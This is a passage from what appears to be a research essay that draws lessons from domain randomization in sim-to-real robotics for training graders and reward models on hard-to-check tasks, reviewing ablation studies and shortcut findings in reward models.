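| Assumption | Robots | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| The real world is one of the training versions | Roughly true if the simulator is good and the ranges are wide | False for whole tasks, but possibly true for the parts that make them up |
| Training often draws versions close to the real one | Engineers can measure the robot and center the ranges on it | Unknown, since there is no agreed measure of distance between tasks |
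| The policy can get from any state to any other in a limited time | True of moving an arm, but not of a cube that falls on the floor | No clear counterpart for a grader that gives a single score |
| The training rewards are correct | The simulator computes them from exact positions | Increasingly false as tasks get harder to check |
| Training finds the policy with the best average | An idealization | An idealization |

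Chen and colleagues showed that without the third assumption, the gap can be proportional to H, the worst possible rate. The first and fourth assumptions are the most serious problems for graders.

Later work has made the theory more precise but mostly kept the assumption that the real system lies within the randomized range. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues studied linear systems in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025). In these systems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. They estimated such a system from N experiments and randomized over the parameter values that were statistically compatible with the data. The controller's excess cost then falls in proportion to 1/N, the best possible rate, so randomizing over a well-chosen range sacrifices little performance when data is plentiful.

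Fujinami and colleagues give an example that shows why an engineer would design for a range of values instead of a single estimate. A system's state grows by 5% per step if nothing controls it, but the engineer estimates the growth at 1%. A controller designed for the estimate is too weak, and the state keeps growing by about 0.8% per step. A controller designed for the worst case in a wide range around the estimate stops the growth. In simulations, randomization also stabilized systems after fewer experiments than designing for the estimate did, though they couldn't prove that it always would.

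Their proof assumes that the real system is linear and, with high probability, within the range. They point out that domain randomization probably owes much of its success in robotics to working even when the simulator has the wrong form. They leave that case open, and it is the one most like the grader's.

In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) proved that training on linear systems reaches the controller with the best average performance if the algorithm draws new versions of the system at every update. The proof requires a starting controller that already stabilizes every version, and a parameter set no more than 1/50,000 across in the units of their model. Roboticists succeed with far wider ranges. For example, Akkaya and colleagues' training ended up varying gravity between 6 and 14 m/s². The proof's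 conditions are evidently much stricter than practice requires, so the lack of a guarantee for graders doesn't show that transfer will fail.

Another option is to fit the range to recordings of the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, proved that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, if the data can distinguish them from all others. If the recordings cover only some situations, the fit can settle on any parameters that would have produced the same recordings. If no version of the simulator matches reality, more data moves the fit toward the closest version, which is still wrong. Expert labels on a narrow set of hard tasks could mislead a grader's developer in the same two ways.

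A bound is also possible without coverage if we assume that nothing changes abruptly. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) proves that the error in a policy's predicted rewards grows at most in proportion to the distance between the training parameters and the real ones. The constant of proportionality can be large, because one of its factors is γ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 99. Such a bound might suit a property like length, where 11 steps are only slightly different from 10. It is harder to apply to a proof that needs an unfamiliar idea, because it isn't clear how far such a proof is from the training tasks or whether accuracy falls gradually over that distance.

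The distance between simulator and reality also matters for safety limits. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a policy's real safety cost is at most its average cost in simulation plus a term that grows with that distance. The average alone can mislead, because a policy with a cost of 0 in half the versions of the simulator and 2 in the other half meets an average limit of 1 but breaks it in any real world that resembles the second half. SPiDR therefore penalizes actions whose results differ a lot between versions, and its policies stayed within the limits on two real robots. But if every version leaves out the same effect, their results can all agree and still be wrong, and the same is true of several graders trained on labels with the same blind spot.

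### Dividing difficulty into parts

The best reply to the objection is that difficulty may have several separate sources. A task can be hard to grade because the solution is long, the subject is unfamiliar, the errors are subtle, or the argument combines many ideas. Developers can vary each of these widely on checkable tasks, using long but routine calculations, simple questions about obscure subjects, short proofs with one subtle mistake, and puzzles that combine two familiar methods. A hard task might then be a new combination of difficulties the grader encountered in training, even though no training task was hard as a whole.

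Length is the easiest part to examine. Suppose a grader judges each step of a solution correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it judges every step correctly is 0.98 to the power of the number of steps:

| Steps in the solution | Chance that every judgment is correct |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 100 | 13% |

The grader still fails on the 100-step solution, even though no individual step is harder and it saw every kind of step in training. To judge every step correctly 90% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.9% of steps, which means making about one-twentieth as many errors as it does now. A developer who tested it only on five-step solutions might think that judging 90% of them correctly was good enough.

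The grader would also err far more often on correct solutions than on flawed ones. If it rejects a solution whenever it marks any step as wrong, it will accept only 13% of flawless 100-step solutions. It will reject nearly all the flawed ones, but often because it marked a sound step as wrong. Zhou and colleagues' graders likewise became more likely to reject correct solutions as problems got harder. Compounding errors could be part of the reason, though their experiment didn't test this.

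Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the grader's mistakes cluster in a few solutions, it will judge more of the long solutions perfectly than the table shows. But step 90 may depend on something in step 4, which makes it harder to judge than any step in a short solution. In that case, accuracy per step would fall as solutions get longer. A developer can find out which effect is stronger by testing the grader on long solutions to checkable problems.

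Combinations are harder to cover. With four parts and ten levels of each, there are 40 individual levels but 10,000 combinations. Training on every level doesn't guarantee that the grader can handle a long solution in an unfamiliar subject with a subtle error. Jin and colleagues cite somewhat encouraging evidence from robotics that most pairs of environmental factors don't make each other worse, but we don't know whether this is true of graders. Developers could find out by varying the parts separately in training, then testing the grader on checkable tasks that combine them.

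The list of things that make a task hard may also be incomplete. Kordi and colleagues found that length and the number of reasoning steps were often poor predictors of which questions models got wrong, so varying them may miss much of what makes a task hard for a model. Bowkis and colleagues pointed out that some hard tasks lack clear criteria for a good answer. A training set of checkable tasks can't include examples of this, because checking an answer requires clear criteria.

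Dividing difficulty into parts therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. This response is most convincing for tasks that are hard to check only because they are long or laborious, such as a large program made of ordinary functions, and least convincing for judgments that people wouldn't know how to make even on a small scale.

### Raising difficulty in stages

Developers might also approach hard tasks gradually, by training a grader on easy tasks, moving on to slightly harder ones once it does well, and repeating. Akkaya and colleagues did something similar with their robot hand, using an algorithm called *automatic domain randomization* (ADR).

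ADR starts with a single version of the simulator, with settings based on measurements of the real hand. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper limit. Draw the other parameters from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy in that version and record how many goals it achieves.
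3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.

Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on versions drawn from the current ranges. The ranges widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them, and nobody has to choose their final width.

The researchers first tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to match a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand:

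| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained with ADR did five times better in reality. Its parameter ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average, by the published measure. The manually chosen ranges had worked better in earlier research, but the researchers had since changed the robot hand and the simulator without retuning them.

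The Rubik's Cube was harder. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. Every trial started from the same scramble, which took 43 successful moves to solve, counting face rotations and turns of the whole cube. The best policy, which used sensors inside the cube to track the angles of the faces, averaged 26.8 moves and solved the cube in two of ten trials. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never solved the cube. Training had used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

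Raising the difficulty in stages made learning faster. New policies trained on fixed ranges from the start improved more slowly than the one trained with ADR, and those trained on the widest ranges took longest. This comparison, made only in simulation, shows that raising the difficulty in stages helps a policy master a wide range, but not that it helps the policy go beyond that range.

The hand's policy also used its memory as Chen and colleagues' theory would suggest. In simulation, its first turn of the cube took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered. A small network could classify the cube as larger or smaller than average from the contents of that memory, and was right more than 80% of the time.

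This differs from training a grader in stages because the simulator gave correct rewards at every stage. The policy earned 5 points for reaching a goal, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and otherwise earned points for getting closer to the goal. The simulator had the cube's exact position, so it could calculate these rewards accurately whether gravity was 6 or 14 m/s².

As tasks get harder, people make more mistakes when labeling a grader's training data, and automatic labels can get worse too. Zheng and colleagues found that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound steps on harder problems, so a developer who labeled steps by whether the final answer was correct would add more false labels at each stage. Using the previous stage's grader to label the next tasks would pass on its mistakes.

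Bad labels would also distort the decision to move to a harder level. Suppose the grader and the labels are each correct on 80% of the solutions at a new level. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the solutions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the developer will see that something is wrong. If they make the same errors, they will agree on every solution. The grader will then appear to be perfect, and an algorithm like ADR will raise the difficulty when it should lower it.

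Training in stages is safer where the labels stay correct as difficulty rises. A developer can take a long solution that is known to be right, insert an error, and make the error subtler at each stage. The developer knows where the error is because they inserted it. This method can train a grader on solutions that almost any reviewer would misjudge, but it requires a correct solution to start from, and for a truly hard task nobody can confirm that they have one.

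## Which kinds of variation carried over to real robots

Training apparently has to cover the properties that determine the right output, but it isn't always obvious which properties those are. Roboticists look for them with *ablations*, experiments that remove one kind of variation from training, or add one to a plain simulator, and measure how the policy's performance changes. The most informative ablations test the policy on a real robot, or at least on real images. Less variation usually makes the simulated task easier, so a policy trained without the variation it will need can look better in simulation.

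### Physical variation for a robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reported an early ablation using the type of robot hand that OpenAI later trained to turn a Rubik's Cube. The team trained a policy in simulation to turn a block, with at most 50 successes per trial. Akkaya and colleagues later reused this task.

The researchers varied three groups of properties. The physics group included the block's weight, the friction of its surfaces and the strength of the motors. "Unmodeled effects" were rough imitations of things the simulator left out, such as motor delays, slack in the joints and small random pushes on the block. Observation noise was random error in the positions that the policy received. The researchers trained a separate policy without each group, and ran each policy ten times on the real hand:

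| Randomization in training | Median successes | Worst and best trials |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| All except observation noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| All except physics | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| All except unmodeled effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Physics randomization and unmodeled effects were clearly important. With full randomization, six of the ten trials beat the best trial without physics randomization. The effect of observation noise is uncertain, because trials varied so much that the drop in the median from 13 to 8.5 could be chance. The motion-capture system that tracked the block also had very little noise. When the researchers used ordinary cameras, which were less accurate, leaving out observation noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Training with observation noise seems to have helped more when the real robot's tracking was noisier.

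Memory was important too, as Chen and colleagues' theory would suggest. Policies without it reached medians of only 3 and 3.5 on the real hand, even though they had trained with every randomization.

Variation also made training much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in the plain simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well with full randomization. The randomizations also worked better for some objects than for others. The hand never turned a sphere more than a few times in a row, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not randomized any parameters related to rolling.

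This ablation doesn't show how physical variation compares with visual variation, because the control policy received positions instead of images and the researchers did not remove the visual randomizations from the camera system's training.

### Table height, camera position and appearance

Jin and colleagues ran by far the largest of these studies, with more than 10,000 trials on a real robot, and compared several kinds of visual and spatial variation. They used a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The five tasks were to press a bell, put a cup on a coaster, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls, and pick up two bottles, one with each arm.

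For each task and each kind of variation, the model learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations. The researchers varied five factors:

- the textures of the walls and table
- the color and position of the lights
- the number and type of irrelevant objects on the table (distractors)
- the height of the table, by up to 3 cm either way
- the position of the camera, by up to 1 cm

On the real robot, they started from a plain base setup and changed the tabletop, the lighting, the objects or the number of distractors, one at a time. They also moved the objects around in every condition. They changed one thing at a time partly because Xie and colleagues had found that such factors affect a policy largely independently. Each policy had 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup. These are the average success rates over the five tasks:

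| Factor varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the table's height by a few centimeters more than tripled the success rate, probably because the correct movement depends on the height. A policy trained at one height can memorize how far to lower the gripper, but one trained at several heights has to estimate the distance from the image. Moving the camera has a similar effect, because an object in the same place on the table appears in a different part of the image. A new tablecloth changes the image but not the correct movement, so it mainly teaches the policy what to ignore.

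One might expect each kind of variation to help most when the same property changes in the test. The detailed counts show something different. This table pools the trials from all five tasks:

| Factor varied in training | Base setup | New backgrounds | New lighting | Distractors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
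| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% |

Training with varied table heights worked better on new backgrounds than training with varied backgrounds did. It also worked better under new lighting than training with varied lighting did, and better among distractors than training with distractors did.

In the base setup, the policy trained without variation failed in 88% of trials, although the researchers had not changed the background, the lighting or the objects. Most of its failures must therefore have come from differences between the simulator and the robot that were present in every condition. A small error in the simulated position of the camera or table would explain why spatial variation helped so much, though Jin and colleagues did not test this. If so, the ranking partly reflects this simulator's errors, and a laboratory with a more accurately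 measured setup might gain less from varying the table height.

Varying appearance helped further when combined with spatial variation. Jin and colleagues trained policies with different table heights, different camera positions and one kind of visual variation. Averaged over four tasks, these policies scored 25.5% with distractors, 27.5% with lighting and 30.8% with backgrounds, compared with 24.1% for table height alone and 34.9% for all five factors. These averages leave out the bell task because its published counts conflict in these settings. They didn't train a policy with only the two spatial factors, so we can't tell exactly how much each visual factor added.

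The researchers also tested the policies in simulation on backgrounds, distractors and other conditions that were absent from training. Success rates were higher than on the real robot, but the order of the five factors was the same. In this case, a simulated test with unfamiliar conditions would have been enough to rank them.

### Changing the scene during a demonstration

In these experiments, each demonstration had the same background, camera position and lighting throughout. Jin and colleagues then changed one of these at every frame. Average success on the real robot rose from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for backgrounds, but only from 12.9% to 13.7% for lighting. They did not change the table height or the distractors during a demonstration, because this could have made the movement impossible to complete.

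They attribute the improvement to the policy no longer being able to rely on a static scene. Some of it may simply come from the greater variety of backgrounds. A demonstration of the bell task lasts about 85 steps, so 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 different backgrounds if the background stays fixed within each demonstration, and up to 8,500 if it changes at every step.

### Realism and practice

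Another option is to make the simulator more realistic. Jin and colleagues tested this with policies trained on all five kinds of variation. The average success rate on the real robot was 15.2% with basic rendering. Ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light through the scene, raised it to about 30%, and higher-quality ray tracing raised it to 37.8%. Jin and colleagues describe the last gain as marginal, but success on the cup task rose from 23% to 41%.

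Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, also found a large benefit from better rendering. They trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects, then tested them on 100 real photographs of each object. As they improved the rendering through eight levels of quality, the average position error across the image fell from 4.37 to 0.53 cm. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, which alone reduced the error to 1.44 cm. A better renderer can therefore help a lot without being close to photorealistic.

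Realistic physics made less difference to Jin and colleagues' robot. When they trained a policy in a simulator with almost no gravity (0.05 m/s² instead of 9.81) and almost no friction, its average success rate on the real robot was about 30%, compared with 37.8% for training with realistic physics. The success rate fell by about three quarters on the hammer task and by half on the bottle task, but only from 63% to 59% on bowl stacking.

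This seems to conflict with the results for the robot hand, which could barely turn the block when trained without physics randomization, but the tasks and training methods were very different. Jin and colleagues' policy imitated demonstrations, and the arm movements that put a cup on a coaster are probably similar even when the physics is wrong. The hand's policy learned by trial and error to turn a block with the fingertips, where each movement depends on friction and weight.

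In some tasks, detailed physics can make transfer worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide a four-legged robot through buildings. The policy chose a direction and speed, and a separate controller moved the legs. They compared two simulators, both using 3D scans of real buildings. One calculated the forces on the legs 240 times per second. The other was much simpler and moved the virtual robot straight to where the chosen speed would take it. Policies trained in the simpler simulator transferred better to the real robot.

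The researchers then tested the policies on Spot, a commercial robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that was not in the training data. Policies trained in the simple simulator reached the goal in all 15 trials. Policies trained in two simulators with detailed physics reached it in 40% and about 67% of trials.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulator was faster, so policies could learn from about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. Policies trained in detailed simulators also overfitted to the simulated leg physics. For example, one type of policy succeeded in 49.8% of trials in the detailed simulator it was trained in, but only 22.3% in another.

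The simple simulator could leave out the legs because Spot's built-in controller handled them. The policy still needed realistic building layouts, which determine the right direction to walk. Truong and colleagues accept that tasks such as handling objects with fingers or learning to walk still need accurate physics, so their result is compatible with the robot-hand experiment. It also fits Jin and colleagues' finding that realism is more useful in some parts of a simulator than in others.

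The simple simulator worked even better with a little realistic variation. The researchers measured the difference between the speed they commanded and Spot's actual speed, 6,000 times for each of two ways of moving, and added similar random errors to the simulator during training. Policies trained this way still succeeded in every trial and took more direct routes.

Practice in simulation can help as much as varying the scenes. Jin and colleagues started with a policy trained to imitate demonstrations without randomization, which succeeded in 5.6% of real trials on average. Reinforcement learning in the same unvaried simulator raised the success rate to 33.4%. With randomization during reinforcement learning, it reached 42.8%, so even the best policy failed more than half the time. One likely reason practice helped is that demonstrations mostly show what happens when everything goes right,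 while a policy that practices also experiences the results of its own mistakes, which adds variation that nobody had to design.

### Where appearance mattered more

Other researchers have found appearance more important than Jin and colleagues did. Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023), in *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, trained a robot arm on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, fitting a nut over a post and straightening a rope. They added kinds of visual variation one after another and ran 20 real trials per task at each stage:

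| Variation in training | Successes in 140 real trials |
|---|---|
| Adjustments to the finished image, such as brightness and contrast | 0 |
| Added textures | 79 |
| Added lighting and object colors | 98 |
| Added camera position, angle and field of view | 125 |

The robot never succeeded without varied textures. Adjusting the brightness, colors and position of a finished image was no substitute for changing the surfaces in the simulated scene.

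But the table does not show that textures were more important than camera position, because textures were varied first, when there were more failures to correct. Varying textures eliminated 79 of 140 failures (56%). When the researchers added camera variation, 42 failures were left, and it eliminated 27 of them (64%). Jin and colleagues tested each factor separately against the same unvaried simulator, so their ranking is easier to interpret.

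The starting conditions also differed. Jin and colleagues used ray tracing and a large model that had already learned from real images and robot demonstrations. Garcia and colleagues used a much smaller network and a less realistic renderer, so they probably had a larger visual gap to overcome. They also aligned the simulated and real cameras with printed markers, which may have left fewer spatial errors for variation to correct.

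They found that high-quality images of real materials worked better as textures than random colors and patterns like those Tobin, Fong and colleagues had used in their tabletop experiment. Small changes in the objects' color made the network more robust, but large ones made it confuse the cubes, which was a problem because the robot sometimes had to choose a red cube over a green one.

To avoid testing every choice on the robot, Garcia and colleagues first trained networks to find colored cubes in 250 real photographs. The average error was 7.55 cm without any variation and 2.52 cm with varied textures. Adding variation in lighting didn't help, but adding variation in object colors reduced the error to 1.62 cm, and adding camera variation reduced it to 1.33 cm. The settings they chose this way worked for all seven robot tasks, including ones that involved pushing or a flexible rope.

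Training in varied simulation could also work better than training on a small amount of real data. The researchers compared their stacking policy with one trained on 150 demonstrations from the real robot, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Both succeeded in all 20 trials in the usual setup. With a patterned cloth on the table, the policy from simulation still succeeded in all 20, but the policy from real data succeeded in only one, because its demonstrations had shown too few kinds of table. Neither policy did well when the camera moved. The policy from simulation succeeded in 11 trials and the policy from real data in 8.

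Results on distractors also conflict. They gave the smallest benefit in Jin and colleagues' study, but Alghonaim and Johns, who trained networks to locate an object in cluttered scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, found that distractors mattered more than textures for estimating its position. The networks did best with both. Tobin, Fong and colleagues had also found that detectors trained without distractors made much larger errors on a cluttered table.

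The tests probably explain much of the difference. A network that only has to locate one object among several gets the answer wrong if it mistakes a distractor for the target. Jin and colleagues' policy usually failed even on a clear table, so learning to ignore distractors could not help much until the policy had learned to reach for the right place. Training with distractors more than doubled its success rate when distractors were present, but only from 4% to 9%.

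### Jakobi's rule

Long before these experiments, researchers had a rule for deciding what to vary. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop small neural networks that controlled robots. The algorithm tested many networks in simulation, kept the best and made altered copies of them.

Jakobi divided a simulation into two parts. The *base set* contains the real features that the robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to the motors. The *implementation aspects* are everything else that affects the simulated robot but has no basis in reality, often because the programmer had to fill a gap with something arbitrary. The rule treats them differently:

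1. Vary the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that no controller can reliably succeed by using them.
2. Vary the base set slightly from trial to trial, by enough to cover the simulator's likely errors. The controller then learns to use these features without depending on their exact values.

In one of Jakobi's experiments, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. The simulator had only about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. It modeled the maze as an endless corridor because the robot's infrared sensors could detect walls only about 8 cm away. This was wrong near the junction, so the simulator varied the sensor readings there randomly from trial to trial. The controllers therefore had to succeed without relying on those readings, and those that did so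 consistently in simulation also worked on the real robot.

Jakobi warned against adding the same amount of noise to every trial. In earlier experiments, controllers had learned to use such noise and failed on the real robot, where it was absent. Noise that is unpredictable from moment to moment can still be a reliable feature of the simulator. Jin and colleagues succeeded while changing the scene at every frame, but this doesn't contradict Jakobi's warning, because their backgrounds and camera positions also differed between demonstrations.

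The rule fits several of the later results. Engineers can vary random wall textures freely because the textures don't represent anything real, but they vary friction and table height around the best estimates of their real values. They can also vary object color freely, unless the robot has to choose objects by color, in which case they vary it around its real value.

Some properties can be varied widely in training even though they determine the right action. Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, trained a robot to pick up objects using millions of meaningless shapes, each made from up to 15 randomly chosen pieces. The robot couldn't learn to ignore shape, because an object's shape determines where to grip it. It then succeeded in 80% of its attempts to grasp real objects.

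Researchers could still vary object shape widely for two reasons. The simulator computed which grips would succeed on each new object, so the training labels stayed correct. The robot could also see the shape with its depth cameras and choose a grip to match. A policy has more difficulty adapting to a property the robot can't observe, such as the weight of an object it hasn't yet lifted. Varying such a property very widely may force the policy to use one cautious action for everything.

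### Why the ranking depends on the task

Smaller studies also disagree about which factors matter most. *AffordSim* (2026) trained four policies to put a banana on a plate and tested each one ten times on a real robot. With varied object positions, backgrounds and lighting, the policies succeeded in 12 of 40 trials. They succeeded in 11 without lighting variation, 7 without background variation, and 2 without position variation. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that spatial variation helps most, although the numbers are small.

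Some simulated tests suggest the opposite. *ARSTAG* (2026) trained policies to pick up a screw and tested them under changed conditions. The policy trained with full variation succeeded in 77.5% of trials. A policy trained without varied backgrounds never succeeded when the background changed. A policy trained without variation in the table's size and position and the height of the robot's torso still succeeded in 70% of trials when those changed. Physical properties mattered more for an excavator that removes obstacles from soil. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), leaving out variation in the soil or obstacles reduced simulated success to below 70%, while leaving out camera variation reduced it only to about 80%. Neither experiment shows that the ranking would be the same on a real machine.

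Visual and physical variation can't always be treated separately, because a policy may use appearance to choose the right action. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) describes policies that learned to push objects from a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. In its controlled experiments, a second simulator stood in for the real world. Making the images from the two settings more alike helped when the physics was the same. When the physics differed, making the settings look identical reduced the success rate, because the policy could no longer tell which physics to expect. Giving the policy a label for the setting restored its performance. Engineers should therefore check whether a policy relies on a visual difference to recognize its setting before they vary or remove that difference.

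These results don't support a universal ranking of the kinds of variation. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) also cites some studies in which physics was the main source of failure and others in which rendering mattered more. In the largest real-world study, varying the properties that change which movement is correct helped most, and varying appearance as well helped further. An engineer with a new task can start there, but still has to find out what the correct action depends on and where the simulator gets those things wrong.

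## Choosing what to vary in a grader's training data

Jin and colleagues' robot learned from varied training to ignore a new tablecloth and to adjust to a different table height. A grader likewise has to learn to keep its score the same when only an answer's formatting changes, and to lower it when a step of the argument becomes invalid. The developer therefore has to separate the properties that make an answer correct from those that merely tend to accompany correct answers in the training data. Otherwise the grader can do well on checkable tasks by relying on the second kind.

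### Shortcuts in reward models

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts like this. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs, or "distribution shifts". Each example had an instruction and two responses, and the model had to pick the one that followed the instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. The main model was LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

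Some shifts were simply large, such as from easy problems to hard ones, English to Spanish, or one subject to another. The model handled many of these well. After training only on Python programming tasks, for example, it picked the better response to 84% of US history questions.

The researchers wanted to distinguish poor generalization from the limits of the underlying model, so they defined *elicitation*:

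El = S ÷ T

Here S is the model's accuracy on the new dataset after training on the old one. T is its best accuracy after training on the new dataset itself, an estimate of what the model is capable of. Elicitation from Python to US history was 87%, which implies T was about 97%.

A second measure, *differential elicitation*, compares the trained model with a simple rule that requires no training:

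DE = (S − Z) ÷ T

Z is the accuracy of always choosing the response whose text the language model assigns the higher probability. If S is 80%, T is 90% and Z is 70%, elicitation is 89% but differential elicitation is only 11%, because this simple rule would have been nearly as accurate.

Clymer and colleagues designed the remaining shifts to expose particular mistakes. In one, the instruction forbids something, such as answering in capital letters, but includes a promise of $100 to anyone who does it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated common misconceptions.

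Across all the shifts, the model chose the more probable text in 70% of examples but the correct response in only 66%. This doesn't prove that training taught it to choose the more probable text. If it had, the model should have done so more often after training on datasets where the more probable text is usually correct, but the researchers found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest that the model may instead have learned to look for features that are common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona.

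They then compared seven training methods on 15 of the most difficult shifts. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which scores responses using the average difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad ones, but it was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse across the 15 shifts, although it was more accurate when the training and test data came from the same dataset (94% vs. 86%). Larger models did better on the shifts that were simply large, but on average no better on the ones designed to expose mistakes.

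A grader's success in an unrelated subject is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same shortcut may work in both subjects. To check whether a grader relies on a shortcut, a developer needs examples where the shortcut gives the wrong verdict. GENIES restricted changes to the training data, so it shows that shortcuts exist but doesn't test whether more varied data would remove them. Current models are also far stronger than LLaMA-30B and may make different mistakes.

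### Sorting the properties of a proof

A grader that decides whether mathematical proofs are valid might train on the theorem that if ab = ac and a is not zero, then b = c. The proof divides both sides by a. Renaming the letters or adding a sentence of explanation changes how the proof looks but not whether it is valid. Deleting "a is not zero" from the theorem makes the same proof invalid.

The robotics results suggest this procedure:

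1. List the ways in which proofs differ. For each one, ask whether changing it alone could change the correct verdict.
2. If it could not, vary it widely, and by the same amount in valid and invalid proofs.
3. If it could, make pairs of examples that differ only in that property, and label each of them.
4. Check the labels afterward, because a supposedly harmless change can break a proof.

The second step requires balance as well as variety. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs, and 80% of the invalid ones are long but only 20% of the valid ones are. A grader that rejects every long proof and accepts every short one will be right 80% of the time. On hard theorems, where nearly all proofs are long, it will reject nearly everything. Adding even longer proofs won't help if most of them are also invalid. Balancing the data is meant to keep the grader from relying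 on length, just as Jakobi's rule is meant to keep a robot's controller from relying on a simulator's arbitrary features.

Balancing these cues has a drawback, because some of them are informative. A three-line proof of a famous conjecture is probably wrong, but a grader that has learned to ignore length can't use that clue. It may therefore score lower on checkable tasks than a grader that uses length. The developer accepts the lower score because the link between length and validity may be different on hard tasks.

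Jakobi's rule allows only slight variation in the properties that matter, but a grader's developer can vary errors widely. As with the random shapes in the grasping experiment, the label stays correct after each change, and the relevant property appears in the grader's input.

This table applies the procedure to the proof grader. It is inferred from the robotics results and experiments on other graders, and no experiment has tested these ranges.

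| Property | Range in training | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not affect validity** | | |
| Length | A few lines to several pages, by adding or removing routine detail | Rejecting long proofs |
| Format and notation | Plain prose, numbered steps, typeset equations, renamed variables | Rewarding a polished appearance |
| Tone | Hesitant to confident | Trusting confident writing |
| Author | Several language models, students, textbooks | Recognizing the style of a weak author |
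| **Affects validity** | | |
| Type of error | Reversed implication, missing case, circular argument, misused theorem, wrong calculation | Looking only for the most common error |
| Place of error | Anywhere from the first line to the last | Checking only the beginning or the conclusion |
| Subtlety of error | Obvious to most readers, down to missed by most experts | Rejecting a proof only when something looks odd |
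| Premises | The same proof with a necessary condition present or absent | Approving any proof that looks familiar |
| Theorem | The same proof attached to a slightly stronger claim | Judging the proof without reading what it should prove |

The last two rows are especially useful because the proof itself doesn't change, so the grader can't use its length, tone or author to tell the two examples apart.

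Varying which language model writes the responses matters because models have recognizable styles. Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write a few well-structured steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions. They also describe an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Translating the questions into other languages lowered accuracy only to 70.3%.

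Labels can be wrong for several reasons. Removing seemingly routine detail may remove a step the proof needs. Deleting a premise the proof never used leaves the proof valid. The original proof may also contain an error that nobody noticed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases in which a verifier rejected a proof the dataset listed as correct, and classified the verifier's objections as critical, minor or nonsense. Most of the objections from GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified real, critical errors that the annotators had missed. Training on the original labels would have penalized a grader for finding those errors.

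A developer also has to decide what "valid" means, because proofs in the middle category, which have a typo or an easily repaired slip, don't clearly belong on either side of the table. If some annotators reject such proofs and others accept them, the grader may learn to predict who labeled the proof.

### A reward model trained on both kinds of pair

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar method to train a general-purpose reward model called Crome. A language model listed the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrote answers to make one attribute better or worse. Crome learned to prefer the better version.

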